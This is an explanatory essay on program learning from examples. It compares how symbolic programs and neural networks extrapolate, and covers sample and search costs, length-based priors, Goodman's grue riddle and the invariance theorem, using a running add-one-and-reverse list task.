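# Extrapolation and sample efficiency when machines learn programs from examples

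## What is claimed for programs, and what counts as extrapolation?

Program learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer infers an executable program from examples of what the program should do. Researchers also call it program induction, inductive program synthesis or programming by example. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, reserves "programming by example" for cases where the learner gets only inputs and outputs, and uses "programming by demonstration" when the user also shows how each output was produced. The usual alternative is to train a neural network, which stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers instead of as code. Advocates of program learning argue that code has an advantage because a program can stay correct far beyond the examples it came from, so a handful of examples is enough to learn it. How much of this holds depends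 on what "beyond" means and on which resources one counts.

A small task illustrates both approaches. A learner receives three lists of numbers, each paired with the correct output list: [7 2 3] with [4 3 8], [3 8] with [9 4], and [4 3 2] with [3 4 5].

The rule is to add one to each number and then reverse the list, so 7 2 3 becomes 8 3 4 and then 4 3 8. The task comes from *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), which describes a system of the same name that learns to write programs in eight domains, including list processing, drawing and physics.

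Ellis and colleagues give the solution as `(map f1 (fold f2 nil x))`, which reads from the inside out. First, `fold` goes through the input list `x` one number at a time and uses the helper routine `f2` to rebuild it in reverse, starting from the empty list `nil`. Then `map` applies `f1`, which adds one, to every number in the result. `map`, `fold` and `nil` belong to a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose building blocks suit one kind of task. A DSL for drawing might instead have commands that move a pen. The choice of language matters a good deal because Ellis and colleagues use it to set the learner's prior, which is the probability the learner assigns to each program before seeing any data. Programs that are shorter in the language get a higher prior probability.

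A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It multiplies and adds its input numbers in layer after layer to produce output numbers. Training compares the outputs with the right answers and adjusts the weights in many small steps that reduce the error. A simple network has a fixed number of inputs, so the two-number list in the example needs special handling, such as padding with a blank. For lists of exactly three numbers, some weights compute the rule perfectly, since each output only has to copy one input and add one. But even a single-layer network has twelve adjustable numbers (nine weights and three offsets), and the two examples of length three give only six equations. Infinitely many settings fit them, and most of these give wrong answers on the next list.

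### The claim and its two halves

Ellis and colleagues write that, compared with purely statistical approaches, symbolic programs "tend to extrapolate rather than merely interpolate". Interpolating means predicting for inputs that lie between or near the training examples, and extrapolating means predicting for inputs outside the region the examples cover. Ellis and colleagues add that this makes learning sample-efficient, since a few examples are often enough to specify the function. They hedge these claims ("intuitively", "tend to", "often") and offer them as motivation for their system, without measurements to support them.

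Extrapolation concerns where a learned rule stays correct, while sample efficiency concerns how much data the learner needed to find it. A learner might need ten million lists to find the add-one-and-reverse rule, and then be right about lists of any length. Another learner might fit a straight line to just two measurements of a gentle curve, and the line may be quite accurate nearby but badly wrong further out. An experiment that shows one property is therefore no evidence for the other. Even if three input-output pairs specify a program, in the sense that they single it out among all the short programs in a language, the learner may still need an impossibly long time to find it.

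It is also debatable whether the program or the learner does the extrapolating. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that a sorting algorithm with a proof of correctness does not "generalise" to all lists in any interesting sense, because no uncertainty remains. He attributes generalisation to the system that produces the program. On that view, the uncertainty lies in the learner's choice of the add-one-and-reverse program over the others that fit the same three pairs, not in running that program on a list of forty numbers. Chollet has since left Google to start Ndea, a laboratory that plans to combine deep learning with program synthesis, as The Decoder reported in *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*.

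### Four ways to lie outside the examples

One way to draw the boundary is geometric. Treat each input as a point in space. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them all; for pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the pins. In symbols, a point x lies in the hull of x₁, …, x_N if

x = λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λ_N = 1.

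A prediction is interpolation if its input lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside. In the running example, the two lists of length three are points in three-dimensional space, and their hull is the line segment between [7 2 3] and [4 3 2]. No other list of whole numbers lies on that segment, because its middle number would have to fall strictly between 2 and 3. Under the hull definition, every new list of three whole numbers therefore requires extrapolation.

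A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent inside a larger space, smooth enough that a small piece of it looks flat. The idea that natural data lie near such a surface gives another boundary: a new input is familiar if it lies on the surface among the training points, and unfamiliar if it lies off the surface. The running example fits this sense poorly. Lists of whole numbers are isolated points, and if the numbers are picked at random, the lists fill the available space evenly instead of lying near a thin surface. Getting a manifold requires a narrower source of lists. If the source produced only lists that rise or fall by equal steps, such as [4 3 2], a starting value and a step would determine each list. All such lists of three numbers would lie in a plane, and [7 2 3] would lie off it.

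Statisticians mostly work with the support of a distribution, roughly the set of inputs that the training source can produce. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines extrapolation as generalising beyond the support. Unlike the hull, the support depends on the source rather than on the particular examples drawn from it. A researcher cannot identify the source from three pairs alone, and so has to state it. Suppose it produces lists of two or three whole numbers, each from 0 to 9.

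Computer scientists often use "extrapolation" in a simpler sense, to mean handling inputs that are longer or larger than any in the training data. A learner that stays correct on longer inputs shows length generalisation. If the source of the examples has a maximum length or size, inputs beyond that maximum are also outside its support. But length and size also measure how far a learner is extrapolating, so it can be tested at twice the training length, or at a hundred times.

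The same new input can count as inside by one of these definitions and outside by another.

| New input | Answer by the rule | Convex hull of the length-three examples | Support of the source | Length and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5 5 5] | [6 6 6] | outside | inside | within the training range |
| [5.5 2.5 2.5] | [3.5 3.5 6.5] | inside | outside (not whole numbers) | within the training range |
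| [70 20 30] | [31 21 71] | outside | outside | larger |
| [1 2 3 4 5] | [6 5 4 3 2] | undefined (a different space) | outside | longer |

DreamCoder's program returns the right answer for every whole-number list in the table. When people say that programs extrapolate, they usually mean cases like the lists of five numbers and the lists of large numbers.

The three pairs don't guarantee those answers. They fit equally well with a rule that adds one and reverses short lists but returns an empty list for lists of more than three elements. Kong and colleagues point out that the right answer outside the support of the training data can be anything, so the problem has no definite solution unless one assumes some relation between that data and the new case. They assume that only features irrelevant to the answer have changed. For example, someone who has learned to recognise cows in pastures can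 recognise one on a beach, because the cow has stayed the same. They prove that recognition can survive any change, however extreme, that affects only a few dimensions of the input, such as a picture's background, but is safe only for moderate changes when all dimensions are affected, as with a new camera angle. Similarly, for numerical functions, *Into the danger zone* (2026) examines what one must assume about a function to extrapolate stably, and relates how far one can go beyond the training domain to how regular the function is.

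A program learner's assumption comes from its language and its preference for short programs. Networks trained in the ordinary way assume much less, and *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) gives this as the reason their performance often degrades quickly far from the data. But it would be hasty to count this in favour of code itself.

 Any learner that made an equally strong and equally correct assumption would gain as much from it.

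### The quarrel over the convex hull

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued that interpolation in the hull sense "almost surely never happens" on any dataset with more than about 100 dimensions. This is a problem for the hull definition because it would count most of what neural networks do as extrapolation. An image with a thousand pixels, for example, is a point in a thousand-dimensional space.

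Ruis (2021), in a blog post also titled *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, illustrates the idea with examples at the corners of a square with sides of length one, and new points that fall anywhere in a square with sides of length three. One new point in nine lands in the hull. With cubes it is one in 27, and in ten dimensions it is one in 59,049. More examples help, but the number needed grows quickly with the dimension. Balestriero and colleagues rely on a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 for points spread uniformly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N examples tends to one if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to zero if N is smaller. The theorem describes a limit, so it is only a rough guide at any particular d, but for 100 dimensions the threshold is about 11 trillion examples.

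The number of examples required depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that holds all the data, even when the data do not fill a ball, as real data do not. Photographs, for example, may occupy a thin surface that needs few numbers to describe. Balestriero and colleagues tested artificial data on a one-dimensional curve that winds through a larger space, and the number of examples required still grew exponentially with the dimension of that space. When they kept the data in a flat four-dimensional slice, adding further dimensions around it made no difference.

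They also looked at real images, and at the internal representations that networks compute from them. One test used ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and a standard image network that had already trained on it. This network turns each image into 512 numbers. With ten of those numbers, picked at random, 90% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images; with 20 the figure was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Since the network classifies new images well, its success cannot depend on their lying inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is no guide to generalisation and ask for better geometric definitions. (They also warn against a confusion of terms: many theorists say that a model is in the "interpolation regime" when it fits its training data with zero error, which has nothing to do with where new points lie.)

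By this definition, a network that labels a new photograph extrapolates, and so does a program that reverses a new list of 100 numbers. The definition therefore doesn't support the slogan that programs extrapolate while networks interpolate. The hull is still useful when inputs have few dimensions, as short lists do, because researchers can compute definitively whether a new input lies outside it. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) presents the hull as one way to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but adds that computing it becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows.

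*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) still cites the argument as a motive for methods that predict outside the support. But a fresh sample from the training source lies inside the support, however many dimensions it has and however far it falls from the hull. The 2021 result concerns samples of this kind, so it implies nothing about how a network performs when the source itself changes. On that question, *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) recalls a long history of work in which networks had difficulty beyond their training set.

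Chollet uses the word "interpolate" differently. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* he argues that networks generalise by interpolating on a learned approximation of the data's manifold. For example, a sequence of small changes can morph one handwritten digit into another along the manifold, with every intermediate image still looking like a digit. The pixel-by-pixel average of the two digits, which lies on the straight line between them in pixel space, is usually an unrecognisable smudge. On this account, a network fits a smooth surface to its training points and interprets a new image using the training points near it on that surface.

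A circle shows how both sides can be right. Joining a thousand training points around the circle into a polygon gives their convex hull. Any new point on the circle lies slightly outside the polygon, so under the hull definition it always requires extrapolation. But it also lies between two close neighbours along the curve, so a learner that has roughly learned the curve will handle it easily. The centre of the circle is well inside the hull but far from all the training points. Ruis quotes David Hume on disputants who attach different ideas to the same terms, and suspects that much of the debate is of this sort, which seems correct as far as the geometry goes.

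The measurements count somewhat against Chollet's picture. He compares deep learning to uncrumpling a ball of paper. If a network fully flattened its data into a sheet of few dimensions, new images would mostly fall inside the hull of the old ones in the network's internal representation. In the ImageNet test they did not, so that network uncrumpled its data only partially at best. A more practical weakness is that nobody can write down the manifold of all photographs, so it is hard to say in advance whether a given input is on it. It is then tempting to decide afterwards, by calling an input "on the manifold" if the network got it right. The account is also hard to apply to the lists in the running example, since no smooth path leads from [3 8] to [4 3 2].

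The manifold account does make a prediction about data. A learner that relies on nearby examples needs them everywhere, so *Deep Learning with Python* calls for dense sampling of the whole manifold, especially near the boundaries between classes. Chollet calls the result local generalisation and contrasts it with the human ability to handle real novelty through abstraction and reasoning. This is the version of the contrast between programs and networks that experiments can test, provided that they use inputs outside a stated support or beyond a stated length.

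### What the learner has to pay

"A few examples" describes only one of several resources that learning uses. People usually measure sample efficiency by the number of labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the right answer. The running example has three, and Ellis and colleagues give five to ten as typical for their tasks.

In other settings the learner isn't given labelled examples and has to act to get its data. If the add-one-and-reverse rule were inside a machine with a keypad, each list the learner typed in would be an action, and the machine's reply would be the data. The learner could choose informative lists, such as [10 20 30 40], which reveals both the addition and the reversal. In a video game or with a robot it has less freedom, because it must first reach the situation it wants to learn about, and a mistake on the way may have serious consequences. Ten labelled examples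 and ten actions are therefore not the same amount of data, and reducing the number needed of one does not imply a reduction in the other.

Search effort is the number of candidate programs the learner tries, or the computing time it spends, before it finds one that fits. The case for programs looks much weaker by this measure. Ellis and colleagues describe a program for sorting lists that their system found in under ten minutes, using a library of routines it had built up earlier. The program takes five function calls with that library and 32 with only the system's initial building blocks. A brute-force search for the longer version would take more than 10⁷² years, even though the examples are the same in both cases. They concede that program induction has had limited impact in AI because search is so hard, and that even a well-designed language has rarely made the search tractable for general-purpose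 algorithms.

Learning the library also took data. DreamCoder built it while cycling through 109 training tasks, including sorting. At five to ten examples each, those tasks supplied roughly 500 to 1,100 examples, though the sorting program nominally needed only a handful. A language model that writes the add-one-and-reverse program from three pairs has used far more data, since it has already trained on enormous amounts of text and code. Whether to count this pretraining data toward the task depends partly on the purpose. Someone with a thousand similar tasks to solve can divide it among them, but someone who wants to know whether the program form itself saves data has to include it.

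The human knowledge built into a learner should be counted too. According to Ellis and colleagues, earlier systems typically needed a carefully engineered DSL, and a designer who includes `map` and `fold` in the language gives the learner information about the tasks it will face. For this reason, Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalisation, which is success on situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, which is success on situations new to its developers as well. A learner with a hand-built DSL can do very well on the system-centric measure even when most of the insight came from the language's designer.

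Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence builds on the same concern. He defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and how difficult the tasks are to generalise on. Roughly, the score is skill and generalisation divided by priors plus experience, so a system cannot score highly just by having a lot of built-in knowledge or training data. The formula leaves out computing time and energy, though Chollet allows that they could be added. Without them, a learner that started with DreamCoder's initial building blocks and searched for 10⁷² years to learn to sort lists would outscore the one that learned in ten minutes, because the faster learner had drawn on 108 other tasks first.

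## Why would a program stay correct beyond its examples?

The argument that a learned program will extrapolate has four premises:

1. A finite program defines an output for inputs of any size.
2. The same code runs on the inputs in the examples and on new ones.
3. The process that produced the data has a short program in the chosen language.
4. The learner finds that program, or another that always gives the same outputs.

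If all four premises hold, the learner's predictions are correct outside the data as well as inside it. Premise 4 is almost the conclusion itself, since a program that always gives the same outputs as the true process can't be wrong about it. The argument would be just as valid without the word "short" in premise 3, but shortness makes premise 4 easier to believe, because learners favour short programs and find them sooner.

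Premises 1 and 2 are about code itself, and people probably have them in mind when they say that programs extrapolate because of their form. For instance, Chaudhuri writes in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* that programs with suitable loops and branches generalise "by construction", because a loop can run over data of any length.

### Following the code on a longer list

No example in the add-one-and-reverse task has more than three numbers, but the program `(map f1 (fold f2 nil x))` can also take a list of five, such as [5 0 8 2 6]. `fold` starts from the right end of the input, so it takes the 6 first, and `f2` puts each number at the end of the new list.

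| Number that `fold` picks up | List after `f2` has added it |
|---|---|
| none yet | [ ] |
| 6 | [6] |
| 2 | [6 2] |
| 8 | [6 2 8] |
| 0 | [6 2 8 0] |
| 5 | [6 2 8 0 5] |

`map` then uses `f1` to add one to each number and returns [7 3 9 1 6], which is correct. Each helper ran five times here, compared with three times on the example [7 2 3]. The code doesn't specify a list length, so a list of a thousand numbers would take a thousand calls to each helper, as long as the computer had enough memory.

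The size of the numbers makes no difference either. The routine `f1` computes `(+ x 1)`, where the variable `x` stands for whatever number comes in, so it treats 70 exactly as it treats 7. A network has to learn from data to treat them the same way. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) describes multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of layered network, as poor at extending even the identity function (return the input unchanged) beyond the space of their training examples.

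`map` and `fold` are both loops, and a loop can run more times than it did on the examples. The system in *Learning to Infer Graphics Programs from Hand-Drawn Images* (2017) infers a drawing program from a sketch, then extends the figure by running the program's loops for longer. A feedforward network cannot do this, because data pass only once through its fixed sequence of layers. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) gives a method for converting simple programs with loops into feedforward networks by turning each loop into a sequence of layers. The method assumes an upper bound on the values of the program's variables. The original program has no such bound, so premise 1 no longer holds after the conversion.

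Programs can also reuse subroutines. Ellis and colleagues describe a sorting program, learned by DreamCoder, that finds the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It does this by calling a library routine, which itself calls learned routines for finding a maximum and filtering a list. If the library routine works on lists of any length, every program that calls it gains that property, but those programs also inherit any fault in the routine.

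Recursion, in which a routine calls itself on a smaller version of the problem, can handle inputs of any length, as a loop can, and can make correctness easier to prove. A recursive routine answers its base cases directly and has rules that reduce every other case towards them. If the base cases and rules are all correct, the routine is correct at every length, by induction.

Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, tested this on a neural network that chooses which small routine to call next. They trained it on 100 step-by-step records of bubble sort, which swaps neighbouring numbers, on arrays of at most two numbers. In one version's training records the routines looped, and in another's they called themselves. Both versions sorted pairs perfectly. The looping version correctly sorted 6.7% of the three-number arrays and none of the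 90-number arrays. The recursive version sorted every test array, including those with 90 numbers. A third version, with only one of the three recursive calls, did little better than the looping one.

The network's working memory resets at each call, so in the recursive version no call depends on the length of the whole array. That leaves a finite number of situations to check. Cai and colleagues checked them all for four tasks, including addition and a variant of bubble sort, which proved the learned programs correct at every length. But the training records spelled out the algorithm step by step. The experiment therefore shows how recursion helps when the network is taught the procedure, and is little evidence about whether a learner could find the procedure from inputs and outputs.

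### Exact steps and accumulating errors

Every time `f1` runs, it adds exactly one. A learned step may be only nearly reliable, and over a long run the difference is large. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that a run of 100 steps is entirely correct is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation round. If a learner gets each step right with probability p and never corrects its mistakes, the number of steps it can complete with overall success rate s is about

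H = ln s / ln p.

If errors are independent, a procedure that is 99% accurate at each step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, this rises to about 693 steps. If every step is exact, errors place no limit on the number of steps.

The figure of 37% depends heavily on independence. Suppose that one run in a hundred gets every step wrong and the others make no mistakes. Average step accuracy is still 99%, but 99% of runs are entirely correct. If instead every run makes exactly one mistake, none is. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, give a formula that needs no independence assumption. Let h_k be the chance of an error at step k when all the earlier steps were right. The chance of a fully correct run of K steps is then

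(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_K),

and the 37% is the special case where every h_k is 0.01.

In practice, the error rate often changes during a run. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary and had them keep a running total of numbers looked up in it. The models became less accurate as the run went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made them more likely to make new ones. Models that reasoned before answering avoided this effect. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, calls the assumption that errors compound independently "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It reports that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

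Small errors can also build up when steps output continuous values. If a network learns `f1` as adding 1.01 instead of 1, applying it a hundred times from 0 gives 101 instead of 100. Rounding to the nearest whole number after each step removes the error, so the answer is exactly 100. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which trains networks to predict planetary orbits, also describes discrete outputs as a form of "error correction".

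Neural networks can also compute exactly if their internal values are rounded. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) built a sorting network that forces each position in the list into one of six discrete states after every step. They trained it on lists of 16 numbers, and it then sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers. Much of the design came from the known algorithm, including ready-made comparisons between neighbouring numbers. Even with this help, when they removed a training signal that marked whether the algorithm's inner loop should continue or stop, the network learned the wrong steps and sorted no lists, even of length 16, although its states were still discrete.

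### A short program that goes wrong

Given premises 1 and 2, a program will give some answer for a new input unless it crashes or runs forever, but the premises don't guarantee that the answer is correct.

Take ten points spaced evenly from x = 0 to x = 1 on the curve sin(2πx), and add a little random noise to each height. A polynomial of degree nine,

y = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w₉x⁹,

has ten coefficients to adjust, so it can pass through all ten points exactly. A few lines of code compute it. They return an output for every number x, they perform the same arithmetic each time, and each step can be as exact as anyone likes. Yet for one such set of points the fitted polynomial gives 0.26 at x = 1, about 186 at x = 1.1 and almost four million at x = 2. The true curve has heights 0, 0.59 and 0 at those places. Fitting the polynomial to a hundred points instead of ten brings it much closer to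 the curve between 0 and 1, but it still fails further out, because any polynomial that isn't constant eventually grows without limit, while a sine wave stays between −1 and 1.

Which premise fails here depends on the language. If the language has only addition, multiplication and stored numbers, with no loops or branches, then every program in it is a polynomial. None of them matches a sine wave everywhere, so premise 3 is false and no amount of searching will help. If the language includes sine as a building block, the true rule is a single short expression, and the fault lies with a learner that chose the polynomial instead. (A learner that counts the coefficients as part of the program's length has some protection, since this polynomial stores ten numbers to reproduce ten heights.)

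Premise 2 isn't true of every program either. For instance, the rival rule that returns an empty list when given more than three numbers contains a branch that none of the examples runs, so its success on the examples is no evidence about that branch.

### Networks as programs

A trained network is itself a program that a computer executes, made up of its weights and the code that multiplies and adds them. The difference between programs and networks therefore can't be that networks aren't programs.

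Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, accepts this as trivially true and proposes a bolder hypothesis, that training a network amounts to a search for simple algorithms built from parts. One of his main examples is a small network that learned to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. It was trained on about 30% of the possible pairs. At first it memorised those and did no better than chance on the rest, but after much more training it suddenly got nearly all of them right. Researchers who examined the weights found that the network had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. The memorised table and the circle method are both programs in the broad sense, and they fit the training pairs equally well, but only the circle method gives correct answers for the other pairs.

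This is good evidence that training can find an algorithm, but weaker evidence about extrapolation, because there are only 12,769 possible pairs and the test pairs came from the same set. Furman also concedes that results this clean are very rare.

*Synthesized Differentiable Programs* relies on the fact that, in theory, one can compile any program into the weights of a sufficiently general network. Code therefore differs from an ordinary feedforward network in particular properties, such as loops without a fixed limit and exact steps, which a designer can build into a network.

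In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) checked whether neural networks trained to answer questions about graphs, which are sets of points joined by edges, stay correct beyond their examples. The training graphs had 10 to 40 points, but each network can handle graphs of any size because it runs the same small circuit of artificial neurons at every point or pair of points. They extracted a logical formula from each trained network and compared it with the correct formula. A match proved the network right on every finite graph of the kind they considered, assuming exact arithmetic.

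One task was to decide whether a path of at most four edges leads from one point to another, and all ten training runs produced a network that passed. When the limit was six edges, two runs passed, and the checker found a counterexample for each of the other eight. All twenty networks satisfy premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 also holds, since the six-edge networks were given the two-edge and four-edge relations as building blocks, and a path of at most six edges is a path of at most two followed by one of at most four. Premise 4 fails in the eight unsuccessful runs, where the short program existed but training didn't find it. The checker could detect these failures only because it already had the correct formula, which nobody has when the rule is unknown.

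The argument therefore depends mostly on premises 3 and 4, which concern the language and the learner. A hand-built DSL often makes premise 3 true, because without one the programs would be "prohibitively long", as Ellis and colleagues write. Premise 4 depends on the search, and *Measuring few-shot extrapolation with program induction* describes efficient search for programs as an unsolved problem.

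## Which program should be chosen when several fit the examples?

The rival rule that returns an empty list for more than three numbers is one of infinitely many wrong programs that fit the running example. Others return an empty list only for more than four numbers, or more than five, and so on. Some go wrong only on lists that contain a 6, and they fit because none of the example inputs has one. For the new list [1 2 3 4], some of these programs return [5 4 3 2] and others return an empty list. Both answers are consistent with the examples, so a learner needs some other basis for choosing between them.

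More examples of the same kind help only partly. A thousand random lists of two or three numbers would rule out the programs that treat 6 specially, but every program that changes its behaviour only for longer lists would still fit.

### Preferring short programs

The usual solution is a prior that favours short programs, as DreamCoder's does. With length measured in bits, Bayes' rule then gives

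P(program | data) ∝ P(data | program) · 2^(−length).

The left side is the posterior, the probability of the program given the data, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Each extra bit of length halves a program's prior. When the data are exact input-output pairs, Ellis and colleagues set P(data | program) to 1 if the program reproduces them and 0 otherwise. The examples therefore only rule out programs, and the odds between any two programs that remain depend only on their lengths.

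To put numbers on this, suppose the language has 16 symbols, so that each takes four bits to write. (Brackets cost nothing if every symbol takes a fixed number of arguments, because a reader can work out where they go.) The general rule, `(map f1 (fold f2 nil x))`, has six symbols, or 24 bits. The rival that gives up after three numbers is

`(if (> (length x) 3) nil (map f1 (fold f2 nil x)))`

and has twelve symbols, or 48 bits. The posterior odds are 2²⁴ to one, or about 17 million to one, in favour of the general rule.

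A program could also just store the answers. The three output lists contain eight numbers, and if each can be any whole number from 1 to 10, storing them takes about 27 bits. That is more than the 24 bits the general rule takes, even without counting the code that tells the inputs apart. The stored table also grows with every example, while the rule stays the same length.

These odds compare the general rule with a single rival. If 17 million different 48-bit programs fit the examples, together they would weigh as much as the general rule. The general rule can also be written in several ways. For example, `(fold f2 nil (map f1 x))` adds one before reversing and is just as short. A prediction therefore depends on the total weight of all the programs that give each answer.

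The formula turns a preference for short programs into exact odds, but it is no evidence that the true rule is short. That is an assumption about the task, and whether it holds also depends on the language used to measure length.

### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed this problem about ordinary words, and called it the new riddle of induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains it with emeralds. Suppose that every emerald examined before some time t was green. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. All the emeralds examined so far are then both green and grue. The evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the first predicts that the next emerald found after t will be green, and the second that it will be blue.

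The definition of "grue" mentions a particular time, but Goodman argues that this does not make the word artificial. He introduces a companion word, "bleen", for things that are examined before t and blue, or not examined before t and green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen". For this speaker, "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time. Because the two vocabularies are symmetrical, nothing in their grammar or meaning makes either one the right choice for predictions.

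The same construction works for programs. It uses two languages that are identical except that one has the building blocks R and N and the other has R* and N*.

| Building block | On lists of up to three numbers | On longer lists |
|---|---|---|
| R | adds one and reverses | adds one and reverses |
| N | returns nothing | returns nothing |
| R* | adds one and reverses | returns nothing |
| N* | returns nothing | adds one and reverses |

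In the language with R and N, the general rule is `(R x)`, which has two symbols, and the rival is `(if (> (length x) 3) (N x) (R x))`, which has nine. In the language with R* and N*, the rival is `(R* x)` and the general rule is `(if (> (length x) 3) (N* x) (R* x))`. At four bits a symbol, the seven-symbol difference gives the shorter program odds of about 268 million to one. For the same three examples, these odds favour the general rule in the first language and the rival in the second.

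When two hypotheses have equally good records, Goodman's own solution is to choose the one whose words are better entrenched, meaning that people have used them in more past predictions. This favors "green", which people have used in many more predictions than "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this describes how people choose their words for prediction but doesn't ultimately justify the choice. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (online 2022) argues that entrenchment fails as a solution.

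Entrenchment describes quite well how people design programming languages. Designers include `map` and `fold` because programmers have found them useful in many earlier tasks, and nobody has had much use for R*. If the next task resembles the earlier ones, this gives some reason to expect that it will also be short to write with `map` and `fold`. But that evidence comes from the earlier tasks, and the three examples add very little to it.

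### The invariance theorem

A well-known theorem seems to make the choice of language harmless. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program that produces it. It depends on the language, so write K_A(x) for language A and K_B(x) for language B. The invariance theorem states that if both languages are universal, meaning that they can express any computation, there is a constant c such that

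|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The proof uses a single interpreter for B, written in A. Any program in B runs in A with this interpreter in front of it, so K_A(x) is at most K_B(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters.

The constant doesn't depend on x, so it becomes negligible when x is large. If c is 10,000 bits, it is 1% of the complexity of an object that takes a million bits to describe. But c can easily exceed the information in a handful of examples. The theorem allows each program's length to shift by up to c bits, so the odds between two programs can change by a factor of up to 2^(2c). In the example with R and R*, a shift of 28 bits for each program is enough to reverse the odds completely, and the three output lists contain only about 27 bits.

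The constant's effect also does not always fade as data accumulate. R and R* give the same output on every list of up to three numbers, so even a million such lists would not change the odds between them. A single list of four numbers would show which is right. The theorem is therefore reassuring about predictions for the kind of input the learner keeps seeing, but much less so about extrapolation beyond a fixed length.

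### Ranking the candidates

*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) names FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, as the most prominent use of programming by example. The user types the desired result for a row or two, and the tool infers a program to fill in the rest of the column. Many programs can fit those examples, so tools of this kind use a ranking function, which scores each candidate and puts the most plausible first.

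In one task from *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (Lee, Koo and colleagues, 2025), the input is "Conger, Minnesota(MN)" and the output is "State: Minnesota". One program that fits this example always returns "State: Minnesota". Another writes "State: " and then copies characters 9 to 17 of the input, and a third writes "State: " and then copies the text between the comma and the bracket. For "Princeton, New Jersey(NJ)", the programs return "State: Minnesota", "State: n, New Je" and "State: New Jersey". A ranking function can rank the third program highest by penalising long stretches of fixed text and fixed character positions. These penalties are a prior too, and a designer can set them by hand or fit them to earlier tasks.

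Wang, Baluta and colleagues (2021) measured how often a synthesiser returns a wrong program when it has few examples. In *SYNGUAR*, they built a synthesiser with a DSL similar to FlashFill's and ran it 32 times on each of 16 common text-editing tasks, such as changing a date format. With four random examples per run, it returned a program equivalent to the intended one in 176 of 512 runs, or 34%. In the other runs, it found a program that fitted the examples but was wrong, although they counted nearly correct programs as wrong too.

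One task was to take the first four words of a string and put commas between them. After two examples, the synthesiser returned a program that took the first two characters of the string as the first word, because in both examples the first separator came after two characters. The synthesiser was still returning wrong programs after nine examples. Wang and colleagues also estimated how many programs in the language fitted the examples at each stage.

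| Examples seen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that still fit | 10⁴² | 10²⁰ | 10¹² | 304,128 | 304,128 | 864 | 144 | 144 | 18 |

The 34% shows how little a learner can conclude from four examples without a good prior. It is not an error rate for FlashFill, because the inputs were random strings and Wang and colleagues deliberately avoided assumptions about which programs are likely. The fifth, ninth and tenth examples eliminated no programs, so a learner that could choose its examples would need fewer.

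### Asking about the inputs that matter

If two candidate programs return different outputs for an input, the learner can ask the user for the right one. In the running example, asking about [5 5 5] would not help, because the general rule and its rival both return [6 6 6]. Asking about [1 2 3 4] would eliminate one of them.

Chan and Cotterell automated this for Python programs. Their method samples candidate programs from a language model and groups those that give the same outputs on a fixed pool of inputs. It then picks the input whose correct output should reduce uncertainty most, obtains that output, and discards the candidates that don't produce it. It stops when one group has more than half of the total weight. If the pool contained no list with more than three items, the general rule and its rival would be in the same group, and the method could not tell them apart.

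The test covered 1,114 Python functions and six fairly small open-weight models. It compared the method with an agent in which the same model chose its own questions. With ten starting examples, the largest gain was from 11% to 33% of functions correct. One model did worse with the method, falling from 26% to 23%, and the best result overall was about 42%.

Chan and Cotterell attribute the remaining errors partly to the models' limited ability to write code that fits the examples. The method also often stopped too early because the language model's prior was overconfident. The leading group was the right one far less often than its weight suggested. A length prior can cause the same problem. With odds of 17 million to one, the method would return the general rule without asking anything. This saves a question but leaves no chance to discover that the prior is wrong.

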